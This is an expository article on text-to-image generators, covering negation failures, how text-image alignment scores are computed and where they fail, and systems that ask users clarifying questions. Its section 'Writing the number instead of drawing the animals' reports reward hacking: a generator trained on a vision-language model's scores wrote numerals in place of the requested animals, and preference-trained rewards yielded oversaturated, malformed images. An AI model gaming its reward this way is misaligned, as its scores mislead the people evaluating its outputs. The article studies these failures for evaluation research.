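One likely cause is that captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched 414 million captions from a commonly used training collection and found a negative word in only 0.7% of them. Even then, the negative word often didn't refer to anything missing from the image. One caption, for a picture of ribs, read "You will NOT fail with this technique". Training on such captions gives a model many examples that link the word "lamp" to lamps, but almost none that link "without a lamp" to bare desks.

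The problem seems to begin in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Many generators use the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Park, Lee and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs of faces with pairs of captions, such as a person wearing glasses and a person not wearing glasses. It chose the correct caption 60.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that three standard versions of CLIP also do poorly, both with captions that wrongly say something in the picture is absent and with captions that correctly say something is absent.

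If the text encoder causes these failures, replacing it should help. Park, Lee and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder further on about 229,000 image–caption pairs whose captions accurately stated what was absent or untrue. They then put the new encoder into two generators without changing anything else. On 107 prompts such as "a man not wearing a hat", the success rate rose from 29.5% to 44.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 30.8% to 42.1% for the larger SDXL.

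Elfatairy and colleagues tried this encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found almost no benefit. The overall score rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, and the score for a single negated statement barely changed. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two versions used different settings for how strongly the prompt guides the image. The prompts also differed from those in the earlier test, many of which excluded objects, while those in NegT2IBench exclude colours, materials and relations. Elfatairy and colleagues suggest that a better encoding helps only if the rest of the generator can act on it. That is plausible, since the generator learned to draw from the old encoder's output, but one imperfect comparison doesn't establish it.

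Another proposed cause is that generators have trouble separating certain concepts. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Negation without Confusion*, observe that generators tend to put bread in "a bakery without bread" but can leave it out of a room. They think the encoding of "bakery" already includes bread because the two often occur together in the training data. Desks and lamps are probably linked in a similar way, but less strongly.

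Their remedy changes only the encoded prompt. For "a shoe without laces", a language model describes some shoes with laces and others that never had any, such as slip-ons and loafers. The program then removes what the encoding shares with the first group of descriptions and keeps what it shares with the second. On prompts that exclude objects, this raised the average score of the generator FLUX.1 from 0.66 to 0.84, which suggests that the encoding caused many of the failures. It helps that shoes without laces have their own names. For a desk without a lamp, which has no special name, the language model would have to describe what is there instead, perhaps a bare desktop in daylight.

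## Whether text-image alignment scores measure depiction

An alignment score is a number that a program gives an image for how well it matches its prompt. Gautam and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of images to test prompts that exclude something, too many for people to check them all, so they used a program to score most of them. Developers use similar programs to compare generators, pick the best of several images and train new models.

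None of these programs works out which scenes an image could depict (the set S) and checks whether they are all among the scenes that make the prompt true (the set D). A score could still be a good guide to whether the image would pass this check, or it could reflect something that often goes with passing, such as the right objects being present or the picture looking professional.

### How the scores are computed

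CLIPScore compares two lists of numbers. CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, turns the prompt into a vector c and the image into a vector v. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

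CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The original paper, *CLIPScore* (2021), proposed the score for checking captions. It reports no negative cosines, but sets any negative value to zero as a precaution. It then multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread scores more evenly between 0 and 1, although a score can exceed 1. A cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75, which doesn't mean that the image satisfies three quarters of the prompt.

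Other scores use a checklist of questions, which a language model writes from the prompt and a vision-language model (a language model that can also process images) answers about the image. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the main versions. TIFA works out the expected answer to each question from the prompt and counts how many answers match. DSG breaks the prompt into small claims, such as "there is a desk", turns each into a yes/no question and counts the yeses. Soft-TIFA averages the probabilities that the model gives to "yes", so a less certain yes adds less to the score.

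VQAScore is the probability of a "yes" answer to a single question containing the whole prompt, roughly "Does this figure show a doctor talking to a nurse?"

A vision-language model can also give the image an overall grade. In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one on experts' reviews to write an assessment, list deductions for particular faults and give a grade from 1 to 10. They report this grade and a weighted checklist score separately because the two methods have different weaknesses. An image can pass every question on a checklist and still make no sense as a whole, while a model giving an overall grade can miss a small error that a checklist would catch.

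The last group of scores comes from models trained on people's choices between images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes HPS v2 and PickScore as versions of CLIP with this extra training, and ImageReward as an adaptation of a similar model, BLIP. These scores predict which image people would prefer, and people prefer images for many reasons besides their fit to the prompt.

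### The doctor and the nurse on a checklist

Suppose a checklist for "a doctor talking to a nurse at a desk without a lamp" has five questions. The table gives invented probabilities of "yes" for two images that are identical except that the second has a lamp on the desk.

| Question | Image without a lamp | Image with a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a doctor? | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Is there a nurse? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
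| Is the doctor talking to the nurse? | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Are they both at a desk? | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Is there a lamp on the desk? | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The image with the lamp violates the prompt and gets the higher score. The method assumes that "yes" is always the right answer, which Ramos and colleagues call the fixed-YES assumption.

Their own score, DEPICT, drops this assumption by asking the vision-language model each question twice, once about the image and once about the prompt alone. Let p be the probability of "yes" for the image and q the probability of "yes" for the prompt. If the model always answers yes or no, the probability that the two answers agree is:

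agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the example, the prompt clearly implies "yes" to the first four questions (q = 1) and "no" to the last (q = 0). The lamp question then contributes 0.95 for the first image, which has no lamp, and 0.05 for the second, which has one. The averages swap, so the first image gets 0.90 and the second gets 0.72.

DEPICT also weights each question by how definitely the prompt determines its answer, using the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the checklist included a question about whether the desk was steel, q would ideally be about 0.5 and the weight about zero, so the choice of steel or oak would hardly affect the score. This is a sensible way to treat a detail the prompt leaves open, but it made little difference in practice because at most 1.4% of the questions in any test collection were this open. The final DEPICT score is the average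 of this weighted checklist and VQAScore.

Even the corrected checklist gives 0.72 to an image that violates the prompt, because averaging lets four high values offset one low one. Multiplying the five values instead would give about 0.58 without the lamp and 0.03 with it. This would reflect the violation better, but it would also lower the scores of long prompts just because they have more questions.

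Averaging scores for the parts of a prompt can give a very different result from judging the whole. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people checked images against each part of prompts such as "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". The best generators got 85.3% of the parts right, but none got more than 35.8% of the prompts entirely right.

### What measuring depiction would require

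If a score measured how well the depicted scene fits the prompt, nothing about the image would affect it except what the image depicts. This suggests four tests, which are an inference from the theories of depiction and not something that philosophers proposed for scores:

- The score should change when a relation is reversed, as when the astronaut rides the horse and the prompt asks for the opposite.
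- It should stay the same when a permitted detail changes, such as the nurse's sex or the material of the desk.
- It should fall when the image violates the prompt, for example by including the lamp.
- It should ignore written words and polish, so a sign reading "doctor and nurse" shouldn't count as a doctor and a nurse, and brighter colours shouldn't help.

The fourth test needs an exception for prompts that specify written words or a particular finish. A shop sign must have the right words on it, and "a vivid poster" calls for bright colours.

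### Relations and negation

CLIPScore does badly on the first test. Ramos and colleagues describe scores of this type as bag-of-words matchers, meaning they depend on which things the prompt mentions but little on how those things are related. "A horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" contain the same words, so such a score can't reliably show which prompt an image satisfies. Nothing in the formula separates a permitted detail from a violation either, since any change to the image can change its vector.

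Ramos and colleagues compared the methods that use vision-language models by running them all on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. One test, Winoground, has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that differ only in word order. A method passes an example only if it matches both images and both captions correctly. In another test, NegBench, the method chooses the right caption for a photograph from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Many of the captions say that something is absent. For GenAI-Bench, the researchers compared the methods' scores with people's ratings of generated images, using a rank correlation that is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

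| Score | Winoground | NegBench | Correlation with people on GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 44.5% | 34.7% | 0.549 |
| Soft-TIFA | 64.8% | 19.1% | 0.546 |
| VQAScore | 75.5% | 84.7% | 0.698 |
| DEPICT | 74.5% | 86.9% | 0.720 |

Replacing the fixed "yes" with the agreement rule raised the checklist's accuracy on NegBench from 19.1% to 88.3%, before VQAScore was added. The diagnosis is clearly right, but the experiment understates how well the old rule can work. The instructions for writing questions require positive phrasing, so "without a lamp" produces "Is there a lamp?" Soft-TIFA came from a benchmark whose prompts contain no negation, but here it was used to score these questions. If the question had been "Is the desk free of lamps?", the expected answer could have stayed "yes."

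DSG's way of breaking up captions also sometimes produces no claims to ask about. This happened with 47% of the purely negative captions that Ramos and colleagues tried. VQAScore avoids both problems because its single question includes the word "without".

DEPICT's gains in agreement with people are much smaller. On GenAI-Bench, its correlation with human ratings was 0.022 higher than VQAScore's. It also came first among these methods on two other collections of human ratings, but by margins that could be due to chance. Across eleven vision-language models and five benchmarks, it was significantly better than its strongest rival in 23 of 55 comparisons and significantly worse in one. The gain was larger on GenAI-Bench prompts that contain negation, where DEPICT's correlation was 0.601, VQAScore's was 0.534 and Soft-TIFA's was 0.062.

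A better vision-language model can improve an alignment metric more than a better formula can. Changing only VQAScore's model, from the 2024 original to a newer one, raised its correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.553 to 0.628. CLIPScore's correlation on the same benchmark is 0.168.

DEPICT may penalize an image for details the prompt leaves open. It uses the same model to answer checklist questions from the image and from the prompt, and Ramos and colleagues warn that an error common to both can look like agreement. DEPICT also instructs the model, when answering from the prompt, to say what a correct image should show, not just what the prompt states. If the prompt didn't specify a nurse's gender, but the model assumed that nurses were women and the checklist asked about it, an image of a male nurse would lose marks.

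Ramos and colleagues also criticise DSG for giving a perfect score to between 31% and 41% of the images, which makes those images impossible to rank against each other. Many of those perfect scores are presumably mistakes. But one would expect a measure of satisfaction to produce ties at the top, because a cat on a red sofa satisfies "a cat on a sofa" exactly as well as a cat on a blue one. Testing a score by its correlation with five-point ratings penalises these ties, so it doesn't purely test whether the score measures satisfaction.

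### Nine scores that mostly disagree

Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues (2026) compared nine alignment scores while testing JoLT, their method for making large, very detailed images. They used 200 prompts written by a language model, most of them crowded with unlikely combinations. One describes a flooded hotel atrium that contains a print shop, reed boats, mechanical clocks, stained-glass fish and citrus trees. They scored 1,600 images, 200 each from JoLT, three rival methods and four configurations used to test JoLT's components.

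The average rank correlation between any two of the nine scores was only about 0.25. Two versions of DSG agreed well (0.88) and two versions of CLIPScore fairly well (0.61), but no pair from different families correlated above 0.48. The overall grade from the model LMM4LMM was almost unrelated to the other scores. With this much disagreement, at most a few of the nine could be measuring depiction.

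This test was unusually difficult for the scores, though. CLIP can process only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it missed the end of some prompts, and it shrinks images 4,096 pixels wide to 224 pixels. All the images also came from the same underlying generator. If several images for a prompt were about equally faithful, small errors in the scores could easily change their ranking. The nine scores might agree much better about whether an ordinary picture shows a red car.

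JoLT had the lowest average of the four main methods on every one of the nine metrics except LMM4LMM. Its average VQAScore, for example, was 0.628, compared with 0.892 for its rival ResDiT. Yet when people compared an image from JoLT with one from ResDiT, they chose JoLT's as the better match to the prompt 68.3% of the time. They also preferred JoLT to a second rival, SEGA, and were about evenly split between JoLT and a third, DemoFusion.

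JoLT deliberately adds plausible details that the main prompt doesn't mention. Koroglu and colleagues suggest that these details can crowd the requested objects and make individual checks fail, while the image as a whole still matches. This explanation doesn't fit VQAScore very well, because VQAScore is based on a single question about the whole prompt. Lower scores are justified if the extra details hide a requested object, such as a clock or a fish, but if the object is still easy to see, the scores are penalising permitted additions.

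The human votes don't settle which of these happened. The same people also said which image was more artistically appealing, and their answers followed nearly the same pattern:

| JoLT compared with | Chose JoLT as the better match | Chose JoLT as more appealing |
|---|---|---|
| SEGA | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| DemoFusion | 48.5% | 46.3% |
| ResDiT | 68.3% | 71.0% |

JoLT may have been better than two of its rivals in both respects, or some people may have said that the picture they liked more was also the better match. If they did, their judgments would fail the test about polish too. Asking people to list what they see in each image before showing them the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

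### Scores that rise with saturated colours

Preference-trained scores have a more obvious problem with polish. *Guidance Matters* (2026) examines the guidance scale, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers a diffusion model. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then combines the estimates:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + ω × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

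When the guidance scale ω is greater than 1, the program exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. High values tend to produce lurid colours and distorted details.

For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the picture was getting worse by then. In a larger test over the same range, most scores rose with the guidance scale. Exceptions included PickScore and a score for aesthetic quality that ignores the prompt.

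The researchers then designed a guidance technique to exploit the problem. On 3,200 prompts, HPS v2 scored its images higher than those from standard guidance 67% of the time. When they set standard guidance to an equivalent strength, the figure fell to 47%. So the technique's apparent advantage came from stronger guidance, which users can also get by changing a setting in the standard method.

Colour may not be the only reason the scores rose. Stronger guidance also tends to bring the image closer to the prompt, and results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the requested objects, improved somewhat as well. A cleaner test would be to increase only the saturation of a finished image and score it again. A preference model might well give the more saturated version a higher score, since people often like bright colours. That would be reasonable for a model of people's taste, but it would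 make the score a poor measure of whether the image shows the nurse.

### When the score is older than the generator

GenEval, released in 2023, has 553 prompts that test properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. It uses an object detector to find the objects and CLIP to identify their colours. Kamath and colleagues compared its results with more than 23,000 human judgments of images from eight generators. The success rate for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 44.8% according to GenEval and 42.5% according to people. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 75.4% according to GenEval and 93.1% according to people.

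Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and attribute it to the detector and CLIP becoming unreliable on images from recent generators. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points on GenEval, so an error of nearly 18 points could easily hide which generator is better. Some of the benchmark's rules were also crude from the start. It works out positions from rectangles drawn around the objects, so it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the rectangles overlap too much.

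*EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GenEval marked 227 of the images made with the EPIC system as failures, but when the researchers had GPT-5.5 check those images, it judged that 190 satisfied the prompt. GPT-5.5 is also an AI system, so its judgments may be wrong too. It checked only the failures, so the result doesn't show how many bad images GenEval had passed.

Kamath and colleagues recommend Soft-TIFA for GenEval 2, their replacement benchmark. In their tests, it ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA; guessing would give 50%. But Ramos and colleagues found that VQAScore performed much better than Soft-TIFA on GenAI-Bench, so the better choice depends on the prompts. GenEval 2 builds its prompts from templates that combine objects, numbers, attributes and relations, which suits a checklist like Soft-TIFA's.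 Kamath and colleagues also expect Soft-TIFA to drift less, because simple questions about a pig's colour may be less sensitive to changes in how generated images look.

### Writing the number instead of drawing the animals

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black and colleagues trained an image generator to produce images that scored higher with LLaVA, a vision-language model. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add writing that resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals.

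The error was to treat a description as a depiction. An image of four turtles under the word "six" depicts four turtles and a word, not six turtles. LLaVA's scores depended partly on the meaning of the text in the image, so they didn't measure what the image depicted.

CLIP can also mistake a written word for the object it names. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Newer vision-language models may be better at distinguishing words from objects, but none of the five benchmarks used for DEPICT was designed to test this.

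Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for image generators as scores going up while people judge the images worse or find unwanted visual patterns in them. Hong and colleagues studied it by training the generator Janus-Pro with different scores as the reward.

Using HPS as the training reward made the images vivid and oversaturated, and lowered their scores for having the right objects in the right arrangement. Using an object detector, or a model trained to judge whether images match their prompts, led to simpler scenes with the objects prominently in view. These images scored higher on the training reward but lower on aesthetic quality. Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly. Every version also produced malformed things, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body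 merged with a bear's head.

To test whether existing scores detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with one clean and one malformed image for the same prompt. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, little better than chance. ImageReward did so in 133 pairs. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

Those ties aren't necessarily errors. If someone asks for a handbag to the left of a toaster, an image where the handbag has a crooked strap may still satisfy the prompt. A score that measured only satisfaction should give that image the same mark as one with a neat strap. The bear's head is a more serious fault, because it is unclear whether that image depicts a person at all.

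As a remedy, Hong and colleagues added a second reward for images without malformed parts, which they developed from about 200 examples. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS during training raised the generator's realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, while its consistency with the prompts hardly changed (0.296 to 0.300). This suggests that malformed details and mismatches with the prompt are largely separate problems, and developers probably need to measure both.

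Another side effect of training is harder to notice in individual images. A generator might start adding a sunset to every outdoor scene. Most prompts that don't mention the time of day allow this, and a checklist based on the prompt wouldn't cover it. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) tests separately for unrequested styles by having a vision-language model answer the same four yes/no questions about every image, regardless of the prompt. Counting the answers can expose a habit that is harmless in a single image but becomes tiresome when repeated across many.

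### Using a score as a proxy

A text-image alignment score can be useful without measuring depiction. For example, if most of a generator's failures are missing objects, a score that detects only missing objects will usually rank the better of two images higher.

There is good evidence that some alignment scores can help improve generated images. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024) reports that using VQAScore to choose the best of three to nine candidate images for each prompt improved human ratings two to three times as much as using PickScore or ImageReward. Training Janus-Pro with the flawed rewards that Hong and colleagues tested still raised its consistency with the prompts on WISE from 0.242 to between 0.29 and 0.32, depending on the reward.

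How far a proxy can be trusted depends on the prompts. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) tests AI judges on pairs of images, where guessing would be right about half the time. On prompts from one benchmark, OneIG-Bench, the top judges chose correctly 73–74% of the time. On prompts from WISE, which require knowledge of the world, the judges' accuracy ranged from 47% to 66%. Someone who needs historically accurate illustrations would be unwise to rely on these judges.

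Researchers usually validate a score by checking its correlation with human ratings. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) object that the images used for this are often easy to tell apart. They tested instead whether scores put images with known errors in the right order and separated different errors clearly. TIFA, DSG and other scores based on vision-language models didn't significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of errors that generators had made naturally. Vision-language models are much better now, so the ranking may have changed, but the method is still good.

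A test of whether a score tracks depiction could go further by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could start with an image of the doctor and the nurse at a bare steel desk, then make separate versions that change the desk to oak, add a lamp, make the colours more saturated, or replace the nurse with a sign reading "nurse". For a prompt such as a dog chasing a cat, they could also reverse the roles. People who hadn't read the prompt would describe each version to confirm that the edit made only the intended change. A good score would fall for the lamp, the sign and the reversed roles, and would barely move for the oak or the colours.

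To justify using the score as a proxy, researchers would also need to test it on the job they want it to do. If a company uses a score to choose one of nine images, it can check whether people who see all nine agree with the choices, and repeat the check when it changes generators. Training a generator on the score requires a stricter test, because training can produce images unlike any the score was validated on. LLaVA might have counted animals correctly in every ordinary photograph and still have miscounted because of the writing. People would therefore have to check images made after the training and count the turtles themselves.

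## How a person can make clear what image they want

If a prompt leaves twenty details open, and each has two options, more than a million pictures satisfy it. Someone who types "a family having breakfast" would be happy with many of the pictures that match it and annoyed by others, but the prompt doesn't show which. She can give the system more information, or the system can ask her for it or guess.

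### Which details each method settles

A longer prompt works well for details that can be named or counted, such as two parents, three children and a plate of toast, but less well for details people don't think to mention. When Pranav M R and colleagues had people describe a photograph they could see the whole time, the typical prompt was 74 words long, and people still added details they had missed when asked questions.

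A company that wants an image of a table it sells should supply a photograph, because no description would get the curve of the legs exactly right. The same applies to someone who wants a picture of her aunt. But a photograph shows more than the person supplying it wants copied, so she has to explain whether she included it for the table, the lighting or the whole room. A rough sketch is better for layout, such as where the table stands and where to leave space for the price. If the image includes children, stick figures are good enough, because nobody will think the sketch shows more than where they sit.

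Choosing among several images works well for qualities that people can recognise more easily than describe, such as the cosiness of a kitchen. Pranav M R and colleagues describe APPO, a system that revises the prompt based on which images the user prefers. Its developers acknowledge that it has trouble recovering a missing key element, such as the main object, because there are too many possibilities to search. If a user wants a family with a dog and none of the images includes a dog, they can't convey that by picking a favourite.

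Editing works best when a picture is nearly right and the user can point to what is wrong, such as a spoon floating above a bowl. It is a clumsy way to change the viewpoint, because almost everything in the picture has to change. Repeated corrections are also tiresome. Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 regular users of image generators, and 55% said that having to keep revising their prompts frustrated them frequently or very frequently.

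Questions from the system work well for finding out what the user has already decided but didn't think to say, including what the picture is for. For example, asking whether the picture is meant to sell the table or the food could be more useful than asking ten questions about the crockery.

### An early system that asked questions

*Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes TIED, a system that puts a language model between the user and the image generator. When a prompt is ambiguous, the language model either generates a question about it or lists possible readings for the user to choose from. For "The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake", the question might be whether the girl is holding the cake.

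In the experiments, a person was given one reading of each prompt and answered as if that was what they meant. The system added the answer to the prompt, and two versions of DALL-E drew the result. When Mehrabi and colleagues had people judge 400 of the images, clarification helped overall but made results worse for some kinds of prompt, including ones like "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate". The generators also rarely managed prompts like "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat", even after the person had clarified which animals were eating and which were being eaten. Those generators are now old, but asking people what they want is of limited use whenever the generator can't draw it.

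### Belief graphs

Hahn and colleagues built agents that ask about details the prompt leaves open, while TIED mostly dealt with prompts that have several meanings. A language model first turns the prompt into a belief graph, a structured list of what the picture might contain. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph includes the breakfast and the table. It also includes details the prompt doesn't mention, such as the style, the time of day, and a fork with a 35% chance of appearing.

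Each thing in the graph has attributes, and each attribute has a list of options with probabilities. The breakfast, for example, has a 9% chance of being American. The language model also gives things and attributes importance scores between 0 and 1, because the type of food probably matters more to the picture than the type of wood.

The first agent uses these numbers to choose its question. It gives each attribute a score:

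score = importance of the thing × importance of the attribute × probability that the thing appears × entropy of the options

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 if one option is certain, and it is highest when all the options are equally likely.

One of the paper's examples is a graph for a picture of a dog chasing a rabbit. The chasing has an importance of 0.9, but the prompt already specifies it, so its entropy is 0 and the agent doesn't ask about it. The rabbit's expression is 80% likely to be scared, 10% determined and 10% playful. This gives an entropy of 0.92 bits, which is multiplied by the attribute's importance of 0.5 to get a score of 0.46. The style of the dog's coat has five fairly likely options, with an entropy of 2.17 bits and an importance of 0.6, so its score is 1.30. If the two animals are equally important, the agent will ask about the coat first. The coat's score is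 higher mainly because the rabbit's expression is already fairly certain, but also because the coat has more options. The effect of the number of options is a weakness of the formula, since a trivial detail can have many options.

The agent puts the question in multiple-choice form, adds the answer to the prompt, builds a new graph from the longer prompt and repeats the process. The user can also correct the graph directly. In the other two agents, a language model chooses the question without a formula. One has access to the graph, while the other has only the conversation and general principles, such as avoiding repetition and making questions easy to answer.

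To test the agents, Hahn and colleagues simulated the user with another language model, which answered questions from a detailed description of a target image. Each agent started with a short prompt and asked 15 questions. The table shows the final images' average VQAScore, which here measures how well they match the full description. COCO and ImageInWords are existing collections of captioned images, and DesignBench is a new set of 30 artistic scenes.

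| How the system chose questions | COCO | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asked none | 0.298 | 0.371 | 0.353 |
| The formula | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.685 |
| A language model that saw the graph | 0.663 | 0.570 | 0.855 |
| A language model that saw only the principles | 0.775 | 0.662 | 0.955 |

Hahn and colleagues summarise this as at least a doubling, although the best agent's gain on ImageInWords was about 1.8 times. In the first row, the generator received only the short prompt, and the score penalised it for missing details that weren't in that prompt. Its low scores therefore don't show that it failed to follow its prompts. The comparison between the agents is fairer, and the best of them didn't use the belief graph to choose its questions. The graph may still be useful because it shows users the system's assumptions.

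People also ranked the four images for each prompt by how close they were to the target. On DesignBench, they put the best agent's image first 54% of the time and the image made without questions first 8%. The gap was much smaller on COCO, at 29% and 17%. Hahn and colleagues report that people preferred the agents' images in more than 80% of cases. They seem to have counted a win for any of the three agents, in which case choosing at random would give 75%.

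### Learning which questions to ask

In a study published in October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues used trial and error to train a language model to ask good questions, rather than telling it how. As described earlier, they removed details from long descriptions of photographs and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests. A simulated user had the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, then wrote a full description of the image, and its reward was the share of missing details it had recovered.

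For each request, the training program ran 32 conversations and compared each one's reward with the group's average. A detail the assistant could easily guess from the request would appear in most of the 32 descriptions, so guessing it did little to raise a conversation's reward above the average. The assistant could do better than average mainly by asking more useful questions.

The researchers tested the assistant on 78 new photographs and compared it with the same model before training. With one question for each missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so training had improved the questions rather than the guesses. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering. With impatient users,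 this version recovered slightly less than the other (65.9% against 69.1%), although it might have been expected to learn to ask the most important questions first.

The trained model's questions were also 22 to 37 words longer on average, so it may have gained partly by asking for more at once. In a separate test, where the assistants could decide when to stop asking, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 percentage points. The advantage fell to 6 to 17 points after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions. That adjustment is probably too severe, because including more of the missing details makes a description longer.

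The researchers then tried both models with 76 people, who completed 456 rounds in total. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, although they wrote longer answers.

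The images also improved more with the trained model, but the improvements were small. Answering questions raised the image's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Two of the other three measures also improved with both models. The third, which compared the written description directly with the photograph, got slightly worse with both, though less so with the trained one.

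### What simulated users can show

A simulated user of this kind already has a specific image in mind, like a witness describing a suspect to a police artist. Both studies provide good evidence that language models can ask questions that help such a user describe the image. That is useful for people who already know what they want to see, such as someone trying to recreate a lost photograph of a childhood kitchen.

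Many people who ask for an image don't have a complete picture in mind for a system to recover. The father who wanted a birthday cake hadn't decided on the colour of the icing, and the participant who asked for a large, bright bedroom hadn't thought of pastel murals. Replacing simulated users with real ones doesn't solve this problem if the experimenter still gives them a target to reproduce, as Pranav M R and colleagues did. They acknowledge that people's preferences may be uncertain or change, and that people may want the assistant to make some of the decisions.

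The scoring also gives credit for everything in a full description of a photograph, including details that the person who wanted the picture might not care about, such as the pattern on a tea towel. In the main results, recovering the tea towel earned as much credit as recovering a missing child. Weighting the details by importance hardly changed the results, but a language model had chosen the weights.

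To find out whether questions help people who have no target image, researchers could let participants bring their own projects. Some would answer questions for five minutes, while others would spend the same time choosing among images or editing them. A week later, the researchers could check which pictures people had used. Use would be harder to score than similarity to a photograph, but closer to what most users care about.

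### Refining an image until it passes a checklist

Some systems try to improve the image without asking the user anything. *RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the prompt into a checklist and keeps working until the image passes. In the first round, it makes four images from the original prompt and four from a rewritten version. A scoring model picks the best image, and a vision-language model checks it against the list, using other programs to locate objects and estimate their distance. The system then rewrites the prompt to address the failures, and from the third round it also edits the best image directly. It stops after two to four rounds, depending on how many requirements remain.

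With the generator FLUX.1-dev, this raised the GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.94, using an average of 18.6 images per prompt. Most of the improvement came from the first round, in which making eight images and keeping the best raised the score to 0.89.

A checklist can catch a missing object or the wrong number of sheep, but it is less reliable when the system has written some of the requirements itself. RAISE instructs the model to infer details that the prompt doesn't state, to choose what seems likely when something is unclear, and to make the image photorealistic by default. So someone who types "a cat" and would have preferred a watercolour might never be shown one.

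One worked example is "a photo of a bear above a clock". In the first round, the best image showed the bear behind the clock. In the second, one image showed the bear standing on top of the clock, which Jiang and colleagues call the key requirement for producing the desired image. The system spent the next round improving that image. It satisfies the prompt, but so would a photograph of a teddy bear on a shelf with a clock hanging underneath. A user who wanted that photograph would get the wrong picture, even though it met every requirement on the system's checklist. The system could easily show her the checklist first and mark which requirements it had added.

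### Instructions, intentions and preferences

The same difficulty arises whenever people delegate something to a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system could try to follow: what a person instructs, what she intends, what her behaviour suggests she prefers, or what she would prefer if she were rational and well informed. Gabriel also discusses people's interests and values. He was writing about AI systems in general, so applying his distinctions to pictures is an inference.

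Suppose a teacher asks for "a Viking warrior" for a history worksheet. Her instruction allows a helmet with or without horns. She intends the picture to be suitable for teaching history, but she imagines horns. She has always picked the most dramatic picture, so her behaviour suggests horns too. If she knew there is no good evidence that Vikings wore horned helmets, she would want a plain one.

Each goal has its own problems. Gabriel illustrates the danger of following instructions too literally with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Intentions can be misinformed, like the teacher's, and they are often incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial and which people fill in later as needed. On that view, it is normal for a user not to have a complete picture in mind.

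Past behaviour is hard to interpret because many goals could explain the same choices. A teacher who has picked dramatic pictures before, for example, may have picked them for their colours. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that the preferences people reveal through their clicks may be underspecified, misinformed or harmful.

A longer prompt gives a fuller instruction, questions can bring out an intention, and choosing among images reveals a preference. But none of these methods will get the teacher a plain helmet if the system only collects information from her. The system also has to give her information, for example by asking, "Vikings probably didn't wear horned helmets. Would you like a plain one?" She can still choose the horns if the worksheet is about popular myths.

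### When to ask and when to guess

Clarifying questions are most worth asking when the user knows the answer and the system doesn't. A question about "cricket" takes a few seconds to answer and rules out half of the likely mistakes. In Hahn and colleagues' survey, 91% of respondents thought that clarifying questions could help them or were likely to, although they were judging a proposed feature they hadn't used.

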